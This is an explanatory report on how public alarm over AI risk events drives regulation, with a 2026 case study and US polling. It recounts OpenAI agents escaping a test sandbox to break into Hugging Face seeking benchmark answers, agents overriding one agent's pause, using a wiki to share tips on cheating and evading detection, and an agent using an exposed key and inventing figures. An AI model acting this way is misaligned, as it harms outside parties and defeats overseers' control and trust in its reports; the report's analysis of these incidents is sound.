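# How public alarm over AI risk events shapes regulation and competition between AI developers

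## How can one alarming event change policy?

Governments can respond to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by letting companies write their own rules, requiring testing and reporting, halting or banning some kinds of system, or pushing development forward so that their own country stays ahead. Which response a government chooses, and when, depends partly on events that frighten people. An *AI risk event* is an AI failure, a demonstration of a new capability, or an insider's warning that makes a danger of AI vivid to the public. Such an event also affects competition among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), because each has to guess whether its rivals will now slow down or press on.

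Some alarming events are failures that do harm or nearly do. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of financial markets that freeze as one AI failure sets off another. A capability demonstration may hurt nobody, but people see a machine do something they had assumed it could not, and revise what they expect of the next one. An insider's warning reveals that someone with a close view of the technology is worried, without any new harm or capability. The alarm of July to December 2026 followed both a failure involving an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) and public warnings by people inside the leading companies.

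AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists half a dozen terms for alarming AI events and notes that people use them inconsistently. By one definition, a *warning shot* must itself be a global catastrophe, and it helps only by making people fear a worse one. Others use the phrase for anything that raises concern, even if it does no harm. Two people can therefore agree on what has happened and still disagree about whether the world has had a warning shot. The most useful definition is an event that stops short of catastrophe but makes a larger future danger credible. A *fire alarm*, another term on the list, is an event that lets everyone know that everyone else accepts it is time to act, so nobody looks foolish for moving first.

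Political scientists use the term *focusing event* for a sudden, rare, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers at once. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) proposes reserving the term for events that happen at a definite time and place. An oil spill or a plane crash fits this definition easily, but an insider's warning or the release of a chatbot fits it poorly because the harm has no identifiable location. Findings about hurricanes and oil spills therefore probably apply to AI, but less closely.

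### Three streams and a window

Research on how events turn into law often starts from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy to find out why some issues reach the point of decision and others never do. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, he concluded that policymaking runs in three separate streams, for problems, policies and politics, and that change becomes possible when someone joins them.

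The problem stream consists of conditions that people think government should address. Many bad conditions never enter it. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) describes what can bring them in: a worsening statistic, feedback from an existing programme, or a focusing event. The policy stream consists of proposed remedies, which specialists draft and refine mostly out of public view. The proposals that survive look technically workable, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who would have to adopt them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and who is in office.

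A *policy window* is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, so that policy can change. Kingdon called the people who bring these three together policy entrepreneurs. Typically, after the press covers an event, an entrepreneur argues that it proves existing policy has failed. The entrepreneur then offers a proposal, usually one that predates the event, and argues that it would have prevented the event or reduced the harm. Office-holders who want voters to see them act take up the proposal. If nobody has a proposal ready, attention tends to move to another problem before anyone can write one.

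The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is an extreme case. Birkland notes that the American political right had wanted many of the act's provisions on intelligence gathering and criminal law for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was created more than a year after them and reported in 2004, so Congress chose its response long before there was an official explanation of what had gone wrong.

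### Why many events change little

The 2019 paper withdraws much of Birkland's earlier, simpler theory, in which an event shows what went wrong, officials learn from it, and they repair the policy that failed. September 11 fits this theory poorly, even within aviation. The hijackers had carried weapons through airport checkpoints and forced cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress addressed both problems, but the debate also covered bomb detectors, checks on airport workers and many other measures that specialists had been discussing before the attacks.

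An alarming event widens the range of remedies under discussion, and institutions then narrow it, not necessarily to the remedy that best fits the cause. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and underfunded school programmes. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few responses it had both the constitutional power and the votes to pass.

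Supporters and opponents of policy change both know that the shock of an alarming event won't last long. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that groups often try to expand or contain the issue after an event. Supporters of change propose as many ideas as they can while the shock lasts. Opponents can warn against hasty decisions and wait for people to recognize the drawbacks of bold action. Their position is easier to defend when the damage is hard to see. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did no visible harm, and the industry told Congress it showed that the safety systems worked. An AI developer whose safeguards stop a misbehaving system can make the same argument, and may sometimes be right.

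Repeated events can draw more attention or less. Two events close together look like a trend, while one might pass for a fluke. But Birkland suspects that events may stop focusing attention if they become common. The theory gives little help in predicting which will happen, because Birkland judges how much an event mattered by what happened in the two years or so after it. Scholars also tend to study fields that are prone to disaster, which may make disasters seem to matter more than they do.

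Wilkinson and colleagues, who write for the London policy institute Chatham House, tried to say what makes the difference. They compared the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and arrived at four factors:

- whether people frame the event as a crisis or as an isolated fault
- whether someone with accepted authority takes charge
- whether institutions that can carry out decisions already exist
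- whether the incentives of the main players line up

WannaCry is the most instructive of the three cases because the same event had different results in Britain and internationally. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Britain had a new national cyber security centre with the technical standing to coordinate a response, and it centralised its handling of cyber crises afterwards. Very little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. Three cases can suggest that these factors matter, but they can't really test it.

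### Why alarm can exceed the evidence, or lag it

Kingdon's streams explain what happens once people are alarmed better than they explain why people become alarmed over one danger and ignore another. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the *availability heuristic*, the psychological finding that people judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an *availability cascade*, talk about a danger makes examples easier to recall, which makes the danger seem more likely, which leads to more talk.

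Two kinds of social influence drive the loop. In an informational cascade, people who know little about an issue take other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. In a reputational cascade, people say what seems acceptable, whatever they privately think. The two reinforce each other. Suppose Ann and Ben say a waste dump is dangerous. Carl has doubts but agrees with them so as not to look callous. Dana hears all three, can't tell that Carl is pretending, and becomes sincerely worried.

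Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. A neighbourhood later grew up beside it. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements and reported that they posed no threat. Frightening stories in the local paper and a door-to-door campaign by a resident, Lois Gibbs, had far more effect than the agency's report. By August the state's health commissioner and President Carter had both declared emergencies. Studies that reported miscarriages and damaged chromosomes made national news before other scientists discredited them, while a panel that endorsed none of the reports of serious illness had hardly any effect. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites over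 five years. Two years later the EPA analysed 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and found no evidence of contamination at Love Canal.

Here too the proposal came first, since the agency had been drafting such a law before the scare began. Kuran and Sunstein call people like Gibbs "availability entrepreneurs" and say they can be found anywhere in society, including government and business. Kuran and Sunstein don't consider every such campaign harmful, because some alert the public to problems that have been neglected for years.

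The same process can also suppress alarm. If the respectable view is that a risk is minor, people who disagree have reason to stay quiet, and their silence reassures everyone else. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that a society may then dismiss a grave danger. Cascades can also shift opinion a long way without new evidence and lead similar countries to opposite views, as happened with nuclear power in France and the United States. Knowing that a belief spread through a cascade doesn't establish whether it is true. That is harder to determine for AI than it was at Love Canal, where investigators could test the soil, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet.

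Kuran and Sunstein want civil servants to be more insulated from sudden public demands, and they also want peer review and cost-benefit analysis. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object to this line of thought in Sunstein's work on risk. They argue that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people should live, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides that part. The objection has some force for AI, because a person might accept an expert's low estimate of the risk of catastrophe and still not want machines to make certain decisions.

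### The release of ChatGPT as a policy window

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try in a web browser, in November 2022. It had about 100 million users within two months. The release hardly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It is closer to another kind that Kingdon included, a symbol that catches on because it captures what people already vaguely sense.

In the problem stream, worry about advanced AI was already about a decade old when ChatGPT was released. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an account of British AI regulation, traces concern about catastrophic risk in the UK to around 2012, when the London company DeepMind began producing impressive results. Regulatory discussion at that time focused instead on bias and discrimination. ChatGPT let millions of people see what the technology could do, though it didn't prove that a catastrophe was coming, and the advances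 surprised even some experts (Cheung 2024, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*). Thousands of researchers signed open letters about the risks, and talk of human extinction reached the headlines. This seems to have been a cascade of both kinds, because outsiders learned from the letters that experts were worried, and the letters also made it less embarrassing to express that worry.

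Governments' responses then depended heavily on which proposals were available in the policy stream. The European Union already had a draft AI Act, so legislators could amend it to cover the general-purpose models behind chatbots. France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, secured weaker requirements for these models before the EU finalised the Act in 2024.

Britain had no such bill. In its 2022 strategy, the government told existing regulators to take a light touch with the uses of AI and left the underlying technology alone. It then set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks, with £100 million over two years, and hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) concluded that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis, which people had framed as a threat to humanity. This is good evidence that framing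 can change government policy, though it comes from one country. Even after the change, Britain did not regulate the development of frontier models, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* points out.

Ulnicane's *Governance fix* identifies the first international initiatives on generative AI as the G7's Hiroshima process, reports from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the British summit. The summit produced a non-binding declaration, and no binding global treaty on frontier AI followed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the politics stream. The United States sees no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China will not let outsiders inspect confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. AI also lacked an existing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which drafted treaties after the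 Chernobyl nuclear disaster.

By 2025 the opportunity for new policy had largely passed. Britain and the United States declined to sign that year's Paris statement on AI, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), and both removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the G7's 2025 statement on AI also omits the word. Most of the new activity came within about two years of the release, roughly the period in which Birkland looks for an event's effects. But the institutes, under new names, outlasted the concern that led to their creation, and so did the AI Act.

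### One event, several remedies

The remedy people choose depends on what they think caused the event, and they can explain a single event in several ways. Birkland asks whether the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska was caused by lax regulation of tankers, a crew that was inattentive that day, or the American appetite for petroleum. The remedy would be new rules in the first case, discipline in the second, and a different energy policy in the third.

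People can agree on every fact of an incident and still want different policies. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its contained computer system and reads private records. Someone who blames poor testing will ask for oversight, with inspections and mandatory reports. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control such systems will ask for a ban. A third person may be struck mainly by how capable the agent was, conclude that a rival country will soon have one like it, and ask for faster AI development, much as many Americans wanted a faster space program after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite.

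However, some advocates start with an advantage. Schiff analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. The overwhelming majority of the events and statistics they cited concerned economic benefits or geopolitical rivalry, and most of the proposals were for measures such as research funding, access to data and a larger skilled workforce. The documents often raised ethical concerns but seldom proposed specific policies to address them. Advocates of faster AI development in Washington therefore had a stock of drafted proposals two years before ChatGPT appeared.

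## What set off the public alarm over AI in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the AI agents broke out of a contained computer system, got into the systems of Hugging Face, and read the company's private data. Hugging Face is a New York start-up that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident made headlines around the world. Seven weeks later, a little-known researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and the alarm became much broader.

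### The Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it ran the test without the filters that normally keep its models from dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The models ran in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of what followed.

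The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that got stuck found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, reached the internet and searched for solutions. Most of them already had the right answer by then, but they had read public material about the benchmark and concluded that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing. At one point an agent reasoned that its task did not cover harming an outside company's systems and paused, but another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

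The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted from July 9 to 13, and Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish, though the company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. Its investigators connected the alert to the intrusion on July 20, and the company told the public on July 21. According to Fortune (2026), one of the main findings of OpenAI's later report was that the company did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into another firm.

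It had missed earlier signs too. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or see what it meant.

The direct harm was limited. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several of the keys and passwords its services use. It found no sign of tampering with its public models and reported the matter to the police. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets that seemed related to benchmark material, one database and some source code repositories. The agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its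 own customers' data.

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" for the world when it published its full technical report on August 26. The incident was a warning shot in the sense used earlier, since it stopped well short of catastrophe. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, so their analysis is an independent check on the agents' behaviour that week, not on everything the company did before and after.

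Politicians reacted quickly. The National (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the incident "extremely alarming". A day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House unveiled a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. By the end of the month, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow development.

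### What OpenAI had not disclosed

On September 4, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki, and four AI safety researchers published a paper about it the same day. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), the agents had used the site since May to swap tips on cheating at tasks and evading detection, and some had impersonated its moderators. The researchers suspect that OpenAI found out in June, because internet addresses associated with the company visited the site then and the agents' posts dropped sharply afterwards.

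OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face affair. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described. The behaviour may have been similar, but this incident involved a wiki that belonged to someone else.

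After the new story, people who worried about the July incident could no longer easily assume that they had heard about the serious cases. By September 17, OpenAI had described six more incidents in the first reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In another case, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on June 18. OpenAI did not find this until August 11, in a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government on September 10 (Mediafax, *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*). Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

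### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on September 8 that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) gives the date as September 7. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching how to train AI models, and he had little public profile. He wrote on the social network X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

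Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were caught in a race to get there first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. According to Nolan's report, OpenAI told reporters in the same week that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model, which supports the charge of racing.

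Fortune (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reported more than 170 million views by September 14.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals.

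Hubinger's figure was one expert's judgement rather than an experimental result, but it was not an outlier. Nolan points to a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger applied a similar number to a single decade, as head of alignment research at a company building the technology.

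### Why the warning spread further than the incident

It is hard to say how much further Coxon's post spread than news of the July incident. Many newspapers covered the incident, so it has no single view count, and a view on X only means that a post appeared on someone's screen. Earlier resignations are a better comparison. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, found that Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, drew about a million views in two days. So the argument alone can't explain the reach of Coxon's post.

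This warning differed from earlier ones in several ways. Current employees confirmed it within about a day. Within about 48 hours, it had drawn responses from Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell", from Bernie Sanders on the left, and from British politicians. Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he would not profit from a higher valuation.

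Whether these differences caused the spread is a matter of interpretation. The confirmations seem the most important, to sceptics and believers alike, because they made it harder to dismiss the resignation as the complaint of one unhappy employee. Cal Newport, who has no sympathy for the companies, found the replies more shocking than the resignation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The message was also simple, since anyone could understand an engineer who said his colleagues expected to be killed by their own product. The Hugging Face incident was frightening only to readers who understood what a sandbox is and why an agent would try to leave one.

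Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Surveys found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, which gave Coxon an audience already hostile to the industry. This helps explain why his warning got a bigger response than Leike's. It doesn't explain why the response was bigger in September than in July, since the backlash was well under way by July. Sharma's post had also got little response, though it appeared just as opinion was turning.

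Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in Kuran and Sunstein's sense. Which accounts happened to share the post first could have pushed it past the point where people spread it because everyone else was. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* offers some evidence for the reputational kind of cascade. It reports that Coxon's exit prompted several other former AI employees to talk about their own resignations and fears, as one would expect if speaking up had become less risky. But they may have just had the same information he had.

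The July incident and Coxon's warning both contributed to the alarm. Without the incident, Coxon would have been describing a danger that most people knew only from films. Marks cited agents that had hacked into real companies as a reason for concern. Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and gave the Hugging Face incident as a major reason.

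### How a success caused alarm

A mathematical proof revived the alarm in November, though nothing had gone wrong. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities around Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct on November 21, though some news reports still called it unchecked on November 23. Giella (2026) noted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Alpöge himself wrote about joy and wonder.

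Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew a darker conclusion. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X on November 22. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, Wang regards the proof as the greatest intellectual feat ever. He argued that if AI can manage that, its limits in other fields do not come from a lack of raw intelligence. He concluded that models will soon be able to automate AI research and improve themselves, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of that process if it were unconstrained.

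The first step of this argument is much stronger than the last. The proof passed its computer checks, and it shows that AI can do work that the best mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer. Research in biology or AI also needs experiments, which take time and can give misleading results. Wang partly acknowledged this by naming know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation as the remaining obstacles, though he predicts that they will fall quickly.

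Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Wang's post drew more than 8 million views in half a day. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, wanted elected officials to do everything they could to stop the leading developers from handing control to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly listed earlier warnings from people in the industry and asked how many more it would take. Sanders and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Sanders had already introduced a bill to that effect with Casar in September, and Ansari had already supported it, although Common Dreams describes their calls as fresh. The proof and Wang's post seem to have prompted politicians to repeat existing demands more than they persuaded other politicians to join them.

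Wang also drew criticism from people who shared his worry. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Meta expected to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI. Wang replied that the path to superintelligence was not inevitable and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months.

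### The sceptics' reading, and the reply

Many computer security experts thought the July incident reflected OpenAI's conduct more than the nature of AI. The company had asked its models to hack, with some safeguards off, and then failed to contain them. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick (2026), a law professor who quotes Guido in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, objects to how OpenAI told the story. She argues that describing a model as able and determined enough to escape advertises the model, especially when the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. She does not think OpenAI staged anything. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines lets the company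 escape responsibility.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, was suspicious of the warnings for another reason. He accused Amodei of seeking *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his claim that fear will produce regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to design proposals that burden the largest developers and favour smaller ones. The charge is harder to make against Coxon, who gave up his stake.

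OpenAI concedes much of what the security experts say. It confirmed that it had deliberately left safeguards off, and it has since tightened its sandboxes and monitoring. The disagreement is over what the incident implies. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, stressed that the models had not developed an agenda of their own and were still pursuing the goal their testers had set. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts this but is not reassured, because researchers have long warned about systems that pursue the goal they were given by means nobody approved. He adds that Anthropic had admitted to three similar incidents, the earliest in April, which makes it harder to blame one careless company.

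OpenAI's models got out through a software flaw that the software's maker did not know about, and a less capable model would probably not have escaped. Klonick writes that they escaped because someone left the door open, which understates what they did. It may well be that OpenAI was careless and that its models were also alarmingly capable.

The later disclosures also weaken the claim that only a strange test could produce such behaviour, because they include three agents that had not been told to hack anything. Financial Express describes a model that was asked a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model found an exposed access key, used it without permission, and invented the figures when it could not get them. The agent that entered the Australian health portal was looking up public spending on medicines. On September 20 an agent in training got around its network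 restrictions while trying to identify the author of a blog post. OpenAI investigated and then suspended training of its most advanced models.

The sceptics have a stronger argument about harm, because the direct damage was small in every case made public so far. The evidence doesn't support claims that a catastrophe nearly happened in July. The counterargument is that the damage was small partly because the agents happened to be seeking the answers to a test.

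This dispute matters for policy. Klonick argues that a kill switch addresses a machine that is too powerful, but that the incident exposed a company whose internal testing had no outside oversight. She prefers mandatory incident reports, independent audits, security standards for testing, and liability for harm to third parties. Someone persuaded by Haggstrom could also want all of these measures but would doubt that they are enough.

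### Timeline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 9–13 | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| July 22 | Two members of the House unveil the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Late July | More than 1,000 AI company employees sign a letter asking for ways to slow development |
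| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report and calls the incident a "warning shot" |
| September 4–5 | Reuters reports the earlier wiki incident, and OpenAI confirms it |
| September 8 | Coxon announces his resignation; Hubinger then gives his estimate of more than 10% |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower development |
| September 14 | Trump rejects new limits on AI; Coxon's posts have passed 170 million views |
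| September | Sanders and Casar introduce a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence |
| September 20 | An OpenAI agent in training gets around its network restrictions; OpenAI later suspends its most advanced training |
| September 29 | Trump and AI executives meet at the White House |
| November 3 | Democrats win control of Congress in the midterm elections |
| November 20 | Alpöge releases the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
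| November 22 | Wang writes that superintelligence is arriving, and calls for a pause and a ban resume |

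## Does public concern move lawmakers?

Most Americans were already worried about AI before July 2026, and polls taken after the summer's events show only small changes. A swing in public opinion therefore can't explain much of what politicians did that autumn. Public concern could still matter if it changes how people vote, or if lawmakers take up a subject because people are talking about it. The evidence for either effect is much weaker than the evidence that people are worried.

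### What Americans thought in autumn 2026

About two weeks after Coxon's post, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults. They found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in the same week, September 24 to 27. It asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the widely quoted total of 73%.

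That total may include many people who think extinction is unlikely, because the wording was "could potentially" and someone who puts the chance at 2% might reasonably be somewhat concerned. Stronger wording gets much lower numbers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI in an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm while 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves, although the summer's incidents and Coxon's warning were mostly about the agents.

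Support for some kind of regulation is broad. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% want more regulation and 12% want less.

More people want to slow AI development than stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults on September 13–15 found that 48% supported a pause and 31% opposed one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

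CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that many people want AI to slow down but also want the United States to develop it faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose in September, 73% prioritized safe development and 23% prioritized staying ahead of other countries, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*.

These polls differ in quality. The AP-NORC poll used a randomly recruited panel, while YouGov, which ran the CBS poll, relies on volunteers. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared only surveys that had recruited people at random, because polls of volunteers can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but a random sample put the figure at 3%. All five surveys Roser compared found more people negative about AI than positive, though the size of the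 gap depended on the answer options. When Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited.

### Did the events change opinion?

Roser's comparison can't show whether opinion changed after OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, because four of the five surveys had ended by then. The best evidence comes from pollsters who asked the same question before and after. Quinnipiac did so in March and September, and *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) gives the March results. Reuters/Ipsos asked voters in August 2025 and again in October 2026 whether AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). The closest match to the AP-NORC question on the speed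 of development is one that Pew Research Center asked in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

| View | Before July 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 63% (February) | 64% (September) | Pew Research Center, then Labow |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) | Birnbaum, then Quinnipiac University Poll |
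| AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | About 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October) | CNA |
| Government should regulate AI more | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) | Navigator Research |

Only the last row shows a rise of more than one point, and we can't tell when in those ten months it happened. The share in the first row may even have fallen. Pew recorded 16% of people as not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three speeds. Among people who gave an opinion, the share answering "too fast" was 75% in February and 65% in September. The two organisations worded their questions differently, so that difference isn't reliable, but it certainly doesn't suggest a surge of alarm.

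Polls of this size would miss a small effect. Quinnipiac's two samples each have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 5. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39% in the month before its September poll. The 39% was the highest figure since it began asking in March, but the rise is within the margin of error. So the events could have moved opinion by 3 or 4 points, but probably not by 10. All of these polls came before the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Wang's warning about it.

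Americans' opinion of AI had soured before Coxon spoke. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year before Quinnipiac's March poll. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that Gallup and Bentley University found a similar shift by May. Many Americans already feared catastrophe in July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% wanted to slow AI down, and about three in four Democrats and Republicans alike thought it could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

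YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, but this measures opinion about AI's speed, not support for regulation. The closest figure on whether government does too little comes from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of 1,320 adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19, 68% said government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. The figure was 65% in February and March. Most of the same people answered both times, which makes the comparison more precise than usual, but the rise was still too small to distinguish from chance.

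### Worry and votes

Politicians have little to fear from voters who worry about AI but vote on other issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from May 29 to June 3. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than 90% of those who thought extinction was likely ranked at least two other issues above AI.

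People who tell pollsters that AI is likely to cause human extinction may still rank it low as a political issue. They may give priority to problems they think politicians can do something about, or to next month's bills. They may also not believe in the risk the same way they believe everyday facts, such as when their rent is due.

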